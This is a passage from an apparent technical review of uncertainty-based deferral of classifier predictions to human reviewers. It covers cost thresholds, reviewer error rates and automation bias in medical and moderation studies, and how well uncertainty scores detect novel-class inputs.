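Both probabilities are for the particular input. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) derives the equivalent rule for a classifier that can hand inputs to a second classifier. The first should hand over an input when the second's probability of being right exceeds its own by more than the penalty for using the second.

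Suppose a wrong answer costs $1,000, a review costs $20 and the reviewer is wrong on 5% of cases. The expected cost of a review is then $20 + 5% × $1,000 = $70, so a review is worthwhile when the network has more than a 7% chance of being wrong. If the reviewer were wrong on 15% of cases, the expected cost would be $170 and the threshold would rise to 17%. The threshold therefore depends on how often reviewers are wrong on flagged cases, and the next section covers the evidence on this.

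Under this rule, the most uncertain inputs are also not always the ones to send. If a photograph is so blurred that the network and the doctor would each be wrong 30% of the time, a review costs $20 and gains nothing. A new photograph would be more useful. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) extends the comparison to several experts with different fees, and to cases where an expert can pay for further information before deciding. A clinic might use such a rule to choose between a general practitioner and a dermatologist.

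Some errors are also worse than others. Suppose we assign a loss of 100 to missing a melanoma, 5 to treating a mole as a melanoma, and 2 to a review by a doctor who is always right. If the network answers "mole" with 97% confidence, the expected loss from accepting the answer is 0.03 × 100 = 3. That is more than the loss from a review, so a doctor should look at it. If the network answers "melanoma" with 70% confidence, the expected loss is 0.30 × 5 = 1.5, which is less than the loss from a review, so the system should accept the answer. A single confidence threshold would either make the opposite decisions or treat both answers alike.

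A network can follow a cost rule without an accurate probability for every input, as long as it places each input on the correct side of the threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that if the threshold is 0.8, it makes no difference whether an answer's probability of being right is 0.88 or 0.96, because both are above it.

The cost rule fails when the network is confident in its label for an input from a novel class. If the network labels a keratosis as melanoma with 99% confidence, the system in the $1,000 example calculates an expected cost of $10 and accepts the label, but the error costs $1,000.

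### How many flags are novel inputs

Most flagged inputs can be familiar even when a system flags novel inputs at a much higher rate, because familiar inputs are usually far more common. Suppose, for illustration, that a system flags 5% of familiar inputs and 40% of novel ones. The table shows the results for 10,000 inputs, and a later section gives measured rates.

| | 1% novel | 10% novel |
|---|---|---|
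| Novel inputs | 100 | 1,000 |
| Familiar inputs flagged | 495 | 450 |
| Novel inputs flagged | 40 | 400 |
| All flags | 535 | 850 |
| Novel share of flags | 7.5% | 47% |
| Novel inputs accepted | 60 | 600 |

If 1% of inputs are novel, a reviewer sees about 12 familiar flagged inputs for every novel one. If 10% are novel, almost half the flagged inputs are novel. The network and the threshold are the same in both cases, so a clinic needs to know how common novel inputs are, as well as the flagging rates, to estimate how likely a flagged input is to be novel.

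Many of the 495 flagged familiar inputs may still be worth checking, because the network's answer may be wrong. ResNet18 was wrong on about 23% of the images its score flagged. If the same rate held here, the network would be wrong on about 114 of the familiar inputs, nearly three times the number of novel inputs found. A reviewer told to check the network's answers would therefore find more of the flags useful than one told to look only for novel inputs.

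The novel inputs that pass can also push the error rate above its target. Suppose developers chose the threshold so that accepted familiar inputs have an error rate of 0.5%. If 1% of inputs are novel, the 60 that pass raise the error rate on all accepted inputs to about 1.1%. If 10% are novel, the 600 that pass raise it to about 7%. The error rate measured on validation data without novel classes would be 0.5% in both cases.

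### When the data come from somewhere else

A threshold can also fail when the classes stay the same. In *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification*, Sadib, Mukit and colleagues (2026) trained five networks to tell benign from malignant thyroid lumps. They used TN5000, a public collection of 5,000 ultrasound images, 71.5% of which show malignant lumps.

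Their system first checked how much the networks disagreed, as measured by mutual information, and sent the image to a radiologist if they disagreed too much. For the remaining images, it recommended a needle biopsy when the average probability of cancer was high, suggested no biopsy when it was low, and sent those in between to the radiologist. The team chose the disagreement threshold so that 80% of validation images would pass the first check. They chose the probability thresholds so that at least 95% of biopsy recommendations would be for malignant lumps and at least 98% of "no biopsy" suggestions would be for benign ones.

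The system came close to these targets on held-out TN5000 images. The team then applied the same thresholds to 614 images from another collection, TN3K. They also tried stricter thresholds, set so that only 50% of the TN5000 validation images passed the first step.

| | TN5000, 80% version | TN3K, 80% version | TN3K, 50% version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent to radiologist | 31.1% | 63.0% | 83.7% |
| Biopsy recommended | 60.0% | 36.0% | 15.3% |
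| No biopsy suggested | 8.9% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Biopsy recommendations for malignant lumps | 95.1% | 62.4% | 76.6% |

The disagreement score responded to the new images. Only 20.5% of them passed the first step in the 50% version, and the radiologist's workload doubled in the 80% version. A hospital could notice such a rise in workload without labels and take it as a warning. But even with the extra reviews, the biopsy recommendations the system still made fell far short of the 95% target in both versions.

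Part of the fall came from the mix of patients, since only 38.4% of the TN3K images were malignant. If the 80% version had treated malignant and benign images as it did in TN5000, that mix alone would have reduced the 95.1% to about 83%. The rest of the fall, to 62.4%, came from the networks doing worse. The probability that a random malignant image got a higher cancer score than a random benign one fell from 0.94 to 0.79. The images came from different sources and the team had to crop them differently, so the study can't show how much each difference contributed.

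The thresholds varied widely even within TN5000. The team repeated the procedure on five splits of the data, using 400 images each time to set the thresholds. The probability below which the system suggested no biopsy ranged from 0.01 to 0.38, and the share of images sent to the radiologist ranged from 22.9% to 39.3%. Rabanser and Papernot show that this kind of sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of validation inputs, so halving it takes four times as many. The pathology study had about a thousand times as many validation examples as each of these splits. Its best methods also stayed above 97% accuracy on reports from two registries not used for training or validation. A threshold can work at a new site, but developers need labelled examples from that site to check whether it does.

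### When flags fall unevenly across classes

A threshold can meet its overall target while the accepted answers for some classes remain poor. *Uncertainty-Aware Single-Channel Surface EMG Classification for Low-Resource Hand Gesture Recognition* (Aydoğan and Cantürk, 2026) describes networks trained to recognize hand gestures from the electrical activity of one forearm muscle. Such a system might control an artificial hand, which could hold its position when the network is unsure. The five classes were rest, fist, two wrist movements and stretching the hand, all equally common. For each of 83 people, the researchers tested a network trained on the other 82.

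Accuracy was about 51% when the network classified every signal. It rose to 68.3% when the network kept only the half of each person's signals it was most confident about. Most of that gain came from the rest class. The table shows which signals the network kept at 50% coverage, with Monte Carlo dropout providing the uncertainty score.

| Class | Share kept | Accuracy on kept signals |
|---|---|---|
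| Rest | 97.5% | 99.7% |
| Fist | 52.5% | 76.5% |
| Wrist flexion | 38.4% | 26.2% |
| Wrist extension | 29.5% | 39.9% |
| Hand stretching | 32.0% | 37.3% |

Rest made up 20% of all the signals but 39% of the accepted ones. Excluding rest, accuracy rose only from 39.5% to 46.5%, so most of the accepted movement commands would still have been wrong. The network was usually right when it predicted rest, but that doesn't much help a person trying to move an artificial hand.

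Aydoğan and Cantürk also tested a fixed threshold, set at the median confidence on the training signals. It should have accepted about half the signals from a new person but accepted only 27.5% on average. Accuracy on the accepted signals was 91.6%, so the threshold erred on the side of caution, but a device that ignores almost three-quarters of its input may be of little use. Networks are often more confident on the examples they trained on than on new ones, which is one reason to set thresholds on separate validation data.

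The pathology study shows the same unevenness with many more classes. In a second comparison, the best method accepted the network's subsite answers for about 37% of the newer reports, with 98% accuracy. The accepted answers covered only 132 of the 312 subsites, so people had to code every report that the network assigned to the others. Hengartner and colleagues note that even an optimal rule may never accept a particular class if its probability never gets high enough. This may be acceptable in a registry, where people can code the rare cancers. In the gesture study, the system accepted hundreds of wrong answers for the difficult classes, which became visible only when coverage and selective risk were calculated separately for each class.

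## What human rechecking achieves

Sending an input to a person improves the result only if the person does better on it than the network would have. A low error rate among the accepted answers doesn't show this, because it leaves out the flagged inputs, which also need answers.

### The error rate of the whole system

Let c be the coverage, r the selective risk and h the reviewer's error rate on the flagged inputs. The error rate over all inputs is then

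$$E = c\,r + (1-c)\,h$$

At 80% coverage, ResNet18 had a selective risk of 0.5%. If a person misclassified 5% of the flagged images, the system's error rate would be 1.4% (0.4% from the network and 1% from the person), compared with 5% for the network alone.

The improvement depends on how the person compares with the network on the same inputs. If q is the network's own error rate on the flagged inputs, review lowers the overall error rate by

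$$(1-c)(q-h)$$

ResNet18 was wrong on 23% of the images its score flagged, so human review in this example improves accuracy by 20% × (23% − 5%) = 3.6 percentage points. If people also got 23% of those images wrong, reviewing them would not improve accuracy.

Developers have to measure h on flagged inputs, because these may be hard for people too. In the example, a person who misclassifies 5% of ordinary images might misclassify 15% of the flagged ones, which would make the system's error rate 3.4% instead of 1.4%.

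The gap can be much larger. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) tested how well people could tell whether an animal was present in photographs from automatic wildlife cameras in the Serengeti. Individual volunteers had labelled such photographs with about 96% accuracy. When the team showed other people only photographs that the network had deferred, with no message about the network, their accuracy was 58.4%. Part of the drop may come from the choice of people and photographs, since the team picked deferred photographs so that the network was right on exactly half. Even so, the volunteers' 96% accuracy was a poor guide to how accurate people would be on the deferred photographs.

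A risk-coverage curve leaves out the reviewers' error rate, h. Konuk, Welch and colleagues (2024) point out in *A framework for assessing joint human-AI systems based on uncertainty estimation* that selective risk (r) normally keeps falling as coverage (c) falls, so the curve makes it look best for the network never to answer. Assuming perfect reviewers leads to the same conclusion, because with h = 0 the system's error rate is c × r, which reaches zero when people handle every input. With real reviewers, the system's error rate at zero coverage is their error rate on all inputs, and its lowest value may lie anywhere between zero and full coverage.

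### Studies that assume a perfect reviewer

Many studies of flagging involve no reviewers. They either ignore the flagged inputs or replace the network's answers with the correct labels.

*Leveraging uncertainty information from deep neural networks for disease detection* (Leibig, Allken and colleagues, 2017) reports an early large test on diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. It applied Monte Carlo dropout to 53,576 retinal photographs and referred those with the most uncertain predictions. The network's accuracy was about 87% on all the photographs and about 90% on the 80% that remained after referral.

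These figures imply that the network was right on about 75% of the referred photographs. Doctors would have to do better than that for the referrals to reduce errors, but the study didn't measure their accuracy. Some of the photographs were probably hard for doctors too, since the most uncertain predictions were mainly for the disease grades on either side of the line between "healthy" and "diseased". At one threshold, nearly 20% of the referred photographs belonged to patients with one healthy and one diseased eye, compared with about 8% of the rest.

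Tan, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Exploiting Uncertainties from Ensemble Learners to Improve Decision-Making in Healthcare AI*, studied the same disease but focused on missed cases. In their scheme, a person checks every photograph that the networks classify as diseased. The person also checks the most uncertain of those classified as healthy, because only these checks can find cases the networks missed. If that person disagrees with the networks, a second person decides.

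They measured the share of these extra checks that would involve a truly diseased eye. An ensemble of varied networks greatly reduced missed cases with a modest increase in checking, and its average prediction was a better guide to which eyes to recheck than the variance among its members' predictions. However, the measure counts every diseased eye sent to a person as a success, and many of the missed cases are in an early stage of the disease, when a person might miss them too.

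Online moderation has a similar problem with far more inputs. Kivlichan, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation*, trained networks to recognize toxic comments on Wikipedia discussion pages and tested them on comments from news sites, which differed in topic and period. Moderators could review only a fixed share α of the comments. The accuracy of the whole system was

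$$\text{system accuracy} = \text{network accuracy} + \alpha \times \text{review efficiency}$$

where review efficiency is the share of reviewed comments that the network had misclassified. This is the improvement formula above with h set to zero. If a network is 95% accurate, moderators review 10% of the comments and 30% of those are network errors, accuracy rises to 98%.

Kivlichan and colleagues got better results from human review when they sent reviewers the comments whose predicted probability of being toxic was closest to 50%. Moderation systems often send the comments with the highest predicted toxicity. But if the network gives a comment a 99% chance of being toxic, it is probably right, and a review is unlikely to change the answer. The improvement held across a range of networks and review capacities.

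Andersen and Maalej (2022), in *Efficient, Uncertainty-based Moderation of Neural Networks Text Classifiers*, asked when moderators should stop reviewing texts. They plotted accuracy against the share of texts reviewed, starting with the most uncertain, and compared the curve with the straight line for texts reviewed in random order. They proposed stopping where the curve is furthest above the line. At that point the curve and the line have the same slope, so the next text is no more likely to have been misclassified by the network than one picked at random from the whole collection.

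"Efficient, Uncertainty-based Moderation of Neural Networks Text Classifiers" tested having people recheck a classifier's least certain predictions, stopping once further checks added little accuracy. On hate speech, film reviews and newsgroup posts, this raised F1 scores, which in this study measured overall accuracy, by 5.1 to 11.2%, to as high as 98 or 99%. It also took up to 73.3% less reviewing than rechecking predictions in random order.

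This stopping point doesn't account for costs. If the network is wrong on 10% of all texts, moderators stop when it has about a 10% chance of being wrong on the next text. If each error costs $1,000 and each review costs $20, a perfect reviewer should continue until that chance falls to 2%.

In both moderation studies, the simulated moderator always chose the recorded label. This assumption is generous for toxic comments, because the recorded labels come from people who often disagree. Kivlichan and colleagues note that the label can depend on how a rater understands the comment or the guidelines. A single moderator would probably disagree with the recorded label most often on the borderline comments that an uncertainty score selects.

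### Recorded decisions by real doctors

A more realistic method is to collect doctors' decisions on every case, then use those decisions for the cases the network would have flagged. Konuk and colleagues did this with 17,119 ultrasound images of ovarian tumors from 3,652 patients at 20 centers. The correct diagnoses came from tissue examination. About 14 doctors assessed each patient's images, out of 66 in total. Half of the 66 had more than five years' experience.

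The doctors made more errors on cases where the network was less certain. But below some level of certainty they still did better than the network, so sending them those cases helped. For all seven kinds of network tested, the combined system did better than either the doctors or the network alone. No uncertainty method was clearly best, and ordinary softmax networks were competitive with more elaborate ones.

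Human review also helped only up to a point. Beyond that, the network was more accurate than the doctors on the next cases in the queue, so further reviews made the results worse. For patients like those in the training data, the best coverage was 95% for a network with temperature scaling and 60% for one of the ensembles.

The team also held back images from two hospitals in one test and from 15 ultrasound devices in another. On images from the unfamiliar devices, the combined system had an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) about 4% higher than either doctors or the network alone, with 75% less work for doctors. In these unfamiliar settings, the network alone lost its advantage over doctors, and the best systems generally relied on doctors more. But the highest reported scores use the best coverage for each network, which a hospital would not know in advance. Konuk and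 colleagues warn that a threshold chosen on familiar data may not suit a new site.

*Human–machine partnership with artificial intelligence for chest radiograph diagnosis* describes a similar division of labor for pneumonia. A network made confident diagnoses for more than half of the test X-rays, and a group of radiologists diagnosed the rest together. The combination was more accurate than either the radiologists or the network alone. A group decision takes longer than one doctor's reading, so a hospital would have to allow for the extra time.

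### Deferral rules that take account of the clinician

A fixed uncertainty threshold depends only on the network, while the cost rule also depends on how likely the reviewer is to be right, which can vary from case to case.

*CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* describes a decision model that divides liver scans between radiologists and a neural network. Radiologists were better at diagnosing cirrhosis, the most advanced scarring, while the network was better at detecting early scarring. Dividing the cases reduced the number of radiologist assessments by 73.7% to 92.0%.

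*Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) introduces a general system of this kind called CoDoC. It works with a diagnostic network that a hospital can't modify. To set it up, developers need the network's confidence score, the clinician's decision and the true diagnosis for each of a set of past cases.

CoDoC uses these cases to estimate how much better or worse the clinician does than the network at each score. Developers choose how heavily to weigh missed disease against false alarms. CoDoC then defers to the clinician at every score where the clinician has the advantage.

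Developers could also try many pairs of thresholds and keep the pair that works best on past cases. With little data, many pairs may work equally well on those cases but differently on new ones. CoDoC reduces this problem by smoothing its estimates, so one unusual patient has less influence on where deferral begins.

Dvijotham and colleagues tested CoDoC on mammograms from 25,856 women in the UK, of whom 414 had a confirmed breast cancer within 39 months. Two readers normally examine each mammogram there, with a third opinion if necessary. The table shows the results when CoDoC deferred either to the first reader or to this whole process.

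| | Cancers detected | Women without cancer correctly cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| First reader alone | 62.7% | 92.8% |
| CoDoC + first reader, set to detect more cancers | 72.6% | 91.8% |
| CoDoC + first reader, set to reduce false alarms | 64.4% | 96.5% |
| Double reading | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| CoDoC + double reading, set to detect more cancers | 71.0% | 95.1% |
| CoDoC + double reading, set to reduce false alarms | 68.3% | 96.9% |

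In the bottom row, CoDoC slightly improved on double reading in both columns. Deferring to double reading also saved about 1.4 human readings per woman. The settings that detected more cancers also gave more false alarms. With the first reader, CoDoC found 72.6% of cancers but gave 21 more false alarms per 1,000 healthy women than the network alone. The study's test for "no worse" allowed a loss of up to five percentage points, which is a wide margin for a network that raises false alarms for only 6.1% of healthy women.

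CoDoC can help only if clinicians do better than the AI system in some range of confidence scores. The team also tried it with five commercial systems that look for signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays. It reduced false alarms by 5 to 15% for three. For the other two, no deferral rule based on the confidence score could have produced a significant improvement.

Some learned deferral rules do not model the clinician. In *Incorporating Uncertainty in Learning to Defer Algorithms for Safe Computer-Aided Diagnosis*, Liu, Gallego and Barbieri (2021) trained 50 diagnostic networks and gave their predictions, with two measures of uncertainty, to another network, which could choose a diagnosis or "defer". They trained this second network with a constant weight for deferral, and evaluated the whole system as if experts were always right.

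With the ensemble's uncertainty, learned deferral deferred fewer X-rays to reach the same F1 score on those it accepted. For fluid around the lungs, it deferred 36% of X-rays with the uncertainty and 69% without it to reach an F1 score of 0.96. For collapsed lungs, it deferred 51% with the uncertainty and 75% without it to reach 0.84.

The learned rule's advantage over a simple threshold was less clear. For heart attacks diagnosed from hospital notes, the learned rule deferred 49% of patients and the threshold 51% at the same F1 score of 0.90. On X-rays the threshold failed completely, because it used only the networks' votes and all 50 networks voted the same way on every image. A second score did no better. Neither score was the predictive entropy of the average probabilities, so the comparison doesn't show how that more standard threshold would have done.

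### How people respond to a deferral

CoDoC and the ovarian study used decisions that doctors made without any message about deferral. A reviewer who receives a flag knows that the network was uncertain, and experiments with real reviewers show that this knowledge can affect how they behave.

Bondi and colleagues recruited 198 people online and showed each of them 80 of the deferred wildlife photographs. Each photograph came with no message, a notice that the network had deferred, the network's prediction, or both the notice and the prediction. The notice alone raised accuracy from 58.4% to 61.9%. The researchers suggest that people inferred that the photograph was difficult and concentrated harder.

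Showing participants the network's prediction reduced their average accuracy from 60.2% to 57.8%. Compared with no message, a prediction shown by itself raised accuracy by 5.1 percentage points when it was right and lowered it by 8.7 points when it was wrong. People often accept a machine's answer too readily, a tendency known as automation bias. Participants followed the network more when they were less confident in their own judgment.

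If these two effects stayed the same, showing the prediction would help once the network was right on more than about 63% of the flagged photographs. In the experiment it was right on 50%. The result may therefore not apply to a network that is usually right on the inputs it flags. Bondi and colleagues also say their specific findings may not hold for other data or more expert reviewers.

Clinicians responded differently in a larger experiment. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues recruited 259 clinicians in nine US states for *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025). The clinicians read descriptions, based on real cases, of hospital patients who were struggling to breathe, and decided how to treat them. The descriptions included test results and a chest X-ray. The patients could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, any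 combination of these or none.

Each clinician first treated three cases without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see all the network's predictions for six more cases. The other 134 saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of the predictions most likely to mislead them. The researchers used the true diagnoses to choose which predictions to hide. They hid every wrong prediction and a few right ones, so this was a nearly ideal flag. The table covers only conditions for which the system would hide a prediction.

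| | No AI | Prediction shown | Prediction hidden, with deferral message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unnecessary treatments (false positives) | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Missed treatments (false negatives) | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Hiding the bad predictions brought unnecessary treatments back to their original level but did not reduce missed ones. A simulation with recorded decisions would have assumed that clinicians return to 62% accuracy when the network defers, so h in the formula would be 38%, but the experiment gave 45%. The rise in missed treatments was statistically significant, though the difference in overall accuracy was not. Jabbour and colleagues note that, for these patients, missing a treatment may do more harm than giving an unnecessary one.

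The clinicians may have taken the deferral notice as a hint that the patient did not have the condition, even though they had to confirm beforehand that it did not mean this. They could also still see the network's predictions for the other conditions, which may have drawn their attention to those. Neither explanation could apply to the wildlife experiment, which had only one question per photograph. This may be why a deferral notice helped in that experiment but caused the clinicians to miss treatments.

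Experience might reduce the problem. Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such tools in their practice, but by only 2 points among those who had. The researchers did not test this difference for statistical significance, and the experienced group also included more physicians and more older clinicians. The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness could have affected the comparison with them, but it could not explain the difference between the two AI groups.

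*Calibrating Reliance*, by Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini, discusses the risks of clinicians relying on a system too much (misuse) or too little (disuse). A reviewer might start to ignore flags if most of them lead to nothing, which is usually called alarm fatigue. This is a particular risk for a reviewer looking only for novel inputs, because most flags may be for familiar ones.

*Leveraging artificial intelligence to reduce diagnostic errors in emergency medicine* warns that AI alerts can interrupt doctors' work, lead them to bypass the system and cause errors. The two experiments can't show how large this effect would be for uncertainty flags. The wildlife survey took 20 to 30 minutes and the clinicians treated nine cases each, whereas a hospital reviewer might see flags every day for years.

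### Whether people and networks find the same inputs hard

Human review works best when people find the flagged inputs easy. *Uncertainty Estimation by Human Perception versus Neural Models* (Mendes, Romano and Garlan, 2025) compares human uncertainty with neural network uncertainty on three collections of everyday photographs. Several people had labelled each photograph, so the researchers could measure human uncertainty as the entropy of those labels and network uncertainty as the entropy of a network's probabilities.

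The correlations were weak. The highest from any of six ways of estimating the network's uncertainty was 0.24 on one collection, 0.005 on another and 0.35 on the third. Even at 0.35, one kind of uncertainty accounts for only about 12% of the variation in the other.

Mendes and colleagues conclude that human and network uncertainty are largely uncorrelated. That may be slightly too strong, since two of the three correlations were positive and statistically significant. Two of the collections had only about four to six human judgments per photograph, so they measure human uncertainty roughly, which probably lowers the correlation. Training on the human labels raised the correlations to 0.34, 0.09 and 0.47.

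A weak correlation between the network's uncertainty and human uncertainty could help human review, because a person may easily recognize an object that the network is uncertain about. But the reviewer may also see no reason for the flag. If the network's answer looks plausible, the reviewer may approve it without much thought, or start to regard the flags as false alarms. A weak correlation also suggests that some inputs people would have found difficult will go unflagged, so nobody will have a chance to discuss them.

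There is evidence that people and networks share some difficulties in more specialized tasks. Rączkowska, Możejko and colleagues (2019), in *ARA*, examined images of bowel tissue on which their network was very certain or very uncertain. The images it was certain about showed typical features of their tissue type, while those it was uncertain about were atypical or could have belonged to another type. They inspected selected examples, so this does not show how often a pathologist would get such images wrong.

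In the wildlife experiment, which did measure errors, people who had not seen the network's prediction were right on 66.3% of the photographs that the network had classified correctly but on only 50.5% of those it had misclassified, about the same as guessing. In such a task, people can add little on the images that the network gets wrong. The ovarian study is more encouraging, because doctors did better than the network on the flagged cases, even though they found those cases harder. Weak correlation across all inputs is compatible with both results, so the only way for a developer to find out which applies is to have reviewers label flagged inputs whose correct answers are known.

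### Reviewers and novel classes

None of these experiments measured how well people handle flagged inputs from a novel class. The wildlife photographs had only two classes, animal present or absent, and the clinicians chose among treatments for three known conditions. The ovarian study changed the hospitals and devices but kept the same diagnoses, so its results concern covariate shift.

Rechecking should bring larger benefits for novel classes because the network is wrong on all of them, so q is 100% and every correct human answer removes an error. A dermatologist who receives the keratosis from the skin example has probably seen many before. Reviewers may do worse in other settings, such as when a moderator encounters slang from an unfamiliar community.

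The reviewer also needs a form that allows "something else" as an answer. If it offers only "melanoma" and "mole", even an expert can't correct the network when the image shows neither. The message to the reviewer might also indicate whether the uncertainty is between two known classes or the input looks unlike any of them. The wildlife results suggest that it may be safer to hide the network's guess until the reviewer has answered. None of these studies tested such a design on novel classes.

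Reviewers can't correct errors on novel inputs that the system doesn't flag. In the earlier example of 10,000 inputs, the system flagged 400 of the 1,000 novel ones. If reviewers identified 90% of those 400 correctly, they would fix 360 errors, but 640 would remain, including 600 on inputs that no person saw. Better reviewers could fix at most 40 more. CoDoC would not solve this either, because it makes the same decision for every input with the same confidence score.

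One alternative is to have a person read every case and ask for another opinion whenever the person and the network disagree. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening* describes such a system for photographs of the back of the eye. The system needed substantially less human reading than having two people examine each photograph, and performed comparably in some settings. A dermatologist working this way could catch a keratosis no matter how confident the network was. But because a person still reads every case, this approach suits places that already pay for two readers better than those that want the network to handle most cases alone.

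## How many novel inputs the flags catch

The threshold for human review has to be high enough that most familiar inputs pass without review, so the number of novel inputs caught depends on how far their uncertainty scores exceed those of familiar inputs. Researchers usually measure this with the novelty AUROC or a miss rate.

### Novelty AUROC and the miss rate

Novelty AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen OOD input has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen in-distribution input. It is 1 if every OOD input scores higher than every in-distribution input, and 0.5 if the score is unrelated to novelty. The 75% reported earlier for newsgroup posts on held-back subjects is a novelty AUROC of 0.75. AUROC stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", which plots the share of OOD inputs flagged against the share of in-distribution inputs flagged as the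 threshold moves.

The miss rate at 95% acceptance is the share of OOD inputs that the system accepts when developers set a single threshold to accept 95% of familiar inputs and flag the other 5%. Papers call this FPR@95, for "false positive rate", because they treat acceptance as the positive result. Lower is better, and flagging inputs at random would give a rate of 95%.

An uncertainty score can have a good AUROC and still miss many novel inputs, because AUROC averages over all thresholds, including some that would flag half of the familiar inputs. Suppose every novel input scores higher than 80% of familiar inputs and lower than the other 20%. The AUROC is 0.80, but a threshold that flags only the top 5% of familiar inputs misses every novel one. Now suppose instead that 60% of novel inputs score higher than every familiar input, and the other 40% have the same distribution of scores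 as familiar inputs. The AUROC is again 0.80 (60% × 1 + 40% × 0.5), but a threshold that flags 5% of familiar inputs misses only 38% of novel ones (40% × 95%).

Real scores usually fall somewhere between these extremes. If the scores of familiar and novel inputs form two bell curves of equal width, then

$$\text{miss rate} = \Phi\left(1.645 - \sqrt{2}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{AUROC})\right)$$

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The table gives some values.

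| Novelty AUROC | Miss rate at 95% acceptance |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 95% |
| 0.70 | 82% |
| 0.80 | 68% |
| 0.90 | 43% |
| 0.95 | 25% |
| 0.99 | 5% |

A clinic that can recheck more inputs can catch more of the novel ones. With an AUROC of 0.80, it would miss 68% of novel inputs if it flagged 5% of familiar ones, and 36% if it flagged 20%.

### Each network's hardest classes

The measured detection rate depends on which novel inputs the researchers chose. ImageNet-O, an earlier test collection, consists of images picked because they fooled one network, ResNet-50. Galil and colleagues found that every other network they tried did better on it than ResNet-50, so ImageNet-O is a poor guide to how hard novel images are to detect in general.

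To avoid this bias, they built a separate test for each of their 525 networks. All the networks classify images into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. The novel classes came from ImageNet-21k, a larger collection with about 20,000 other classes. They removed classes that overlapped with a known class, such as "bear", which includes the known class "brown bear". They also removed classes of objects that tend to appear with a known one, as pool tables and pool balls do.

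Each network first classified 150 images from every novel class. The team used the network's average confidence on these images as the measure of the class's difficulty, since a flag is unlikely to catch images that the network is confident about. They sorted the classes by difficulty and took eleven groups of 1,000 classes at equal steps, from level 0 (the easiest) to level 10 (the hardest). They then measured the novelty AUROC on 50 other images from each class.

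With the top softmax probability as the score, every network got worse at detecting novel inputs as difficulty rose, and at level 10 detection was close to chance. This is partly by design, because each network's level 10 contains the novel classes on which it is most confident. But the team measured difficulty and detection on different images, so a few unusual images can't explain the result. Each network has about a thousand novel classes that its confidence barely separates from familiar ones, and users who don't control their inputs could encounter any of them.

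The hardest classes mostly differ between networks. Most novel classes appeared at each difficulty level for at least one network, so a class that one network misses may be easy for another. The viceroy butterfly is an exception. All 525 networks mostly mistook it for the monarch, and it is one of the few classes that reached level 10 for most or all of them. Switching networks would not help much with a look-alike like this.

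ODIN, a scoring method that uses a high temperature, improved detection for most networks but worsened it for some. For the best network, a large vision transformer called ViT-L/32-384, it raised the AUROC by 0.4% at level 0 and by 9% at level 10. Using the maximum logit instead of softmax worsened detection for most networks, but improved it by 10.6% for this one and gave the best detection in the study. Monte Carlo dropout with 30 runs also helped, especially at the easier levels, but was only slightly better than computing the entropy from a single run.

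### Miss rates of ImageNet networks

Li and colleagues measured miss rates for 14 ImageNet networks on three collections. ImageNet-OOD contains other classes from ImageNet-21k, Textures contains pictures of patterns such as stripes, and iNaturalist contains photographs of wild species. When the top softmax probability was used to flag images, the networks missed 66.5% of the OOD images on average. The average miss rates for entropy, energy and the maximum logit were all above 60%.

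These rates are close to the 60% assumed in the earlier example of 10,000 inputs. The table shows how much the miss rate varies between networks.

| Network | ImageNet-OOD, top probability | ImageNet-OOD, maximum logit | Textures, top probability | Textures, maximum logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 83.2% | 84.6% | 71.0% | 57.1% |
| ResNet-50 | 77.4% | 80.4% | 66.2% | 54.4% |
| ConvNeXt V2-L | 69.6% | 71.0% | 55.1% | 46.8% |
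| ViT-G/14 DINOv2 | 56.2% | 44.8% | 48.0% | 34.4% |

The network in the bottom row is by far the largest and learned from 142 million images before it learned the ImageNet classes. It caught the most novel images, but even its best result left a third of them unflagged. The maximum logit caught more textures than the top probability for all four networks. On ImageNet-OOD, whose images look more like the training data, using it instead of the top probability helped only the largest network. Li and colleagues attribute the misses to what classifiers learn to do, an argument covered in the next section.

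They also tested BART, a language model trained to classify whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. It classified 96.3% of familiar sentence pairs correctly. On pairs drawn from image captions (the SNLI collection), all four scores missed 95% to 96% of the pairs, which is no better than chance. On pairs adapted from questions about Wikipedia articles (QNLI), the miss rates were 83% to 88% according to the paper's table, but above 92% according to its text.

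The SNLI result is less alarming than it looks, because the miss rate counts every accepted OOD input as a failure, even correctly classified ones. SNLI uses the same three labels as the training data, so this is a covariate shift and the network may have classified many of the pairs correctly.

### "Novel" images that contain familiar objects

Errors in the test collections also inflate miss rates. For *In or Out?* (2023), Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein inspected 400 random images from each of the popular collections. They found an object from one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes in 38.2% of the images from Galil and colleagues' benchmark and in 25.6% of those from Textures. The "striped" class in Textures often shows zebras, which are an ImageNet class. Li and colleagues had found that no score did much better than chance on "striped" images, perhaps partly because the networks recognized the zebras.

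This problem penalizes better networks more. One photograph shows a flying fox, a bat that is not among the ImageNet classes, with oranges in the background. The test counted a vision transformer's confident answer of "orange" as a miss and ResNet-50's wrong, low-confidence answer of "squirrel monkey" as a success.

As a rough calculation, suppose a network accepts 95% of the Textures images that contain a familiar object, the same rate as for other familiar images. Removing all the images with familiar objects would then lower ResNet-50's miss rate with the top probability from 66% to 56%, and the largest network's miss rate with the maximum logit from 34% to 14%. The real correction is probably smaller, because networks fail to detect many background objects. When Bitterwolf and colleagues removed such images from four collections, miss rates fell substantially, in some cases by more than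 half.

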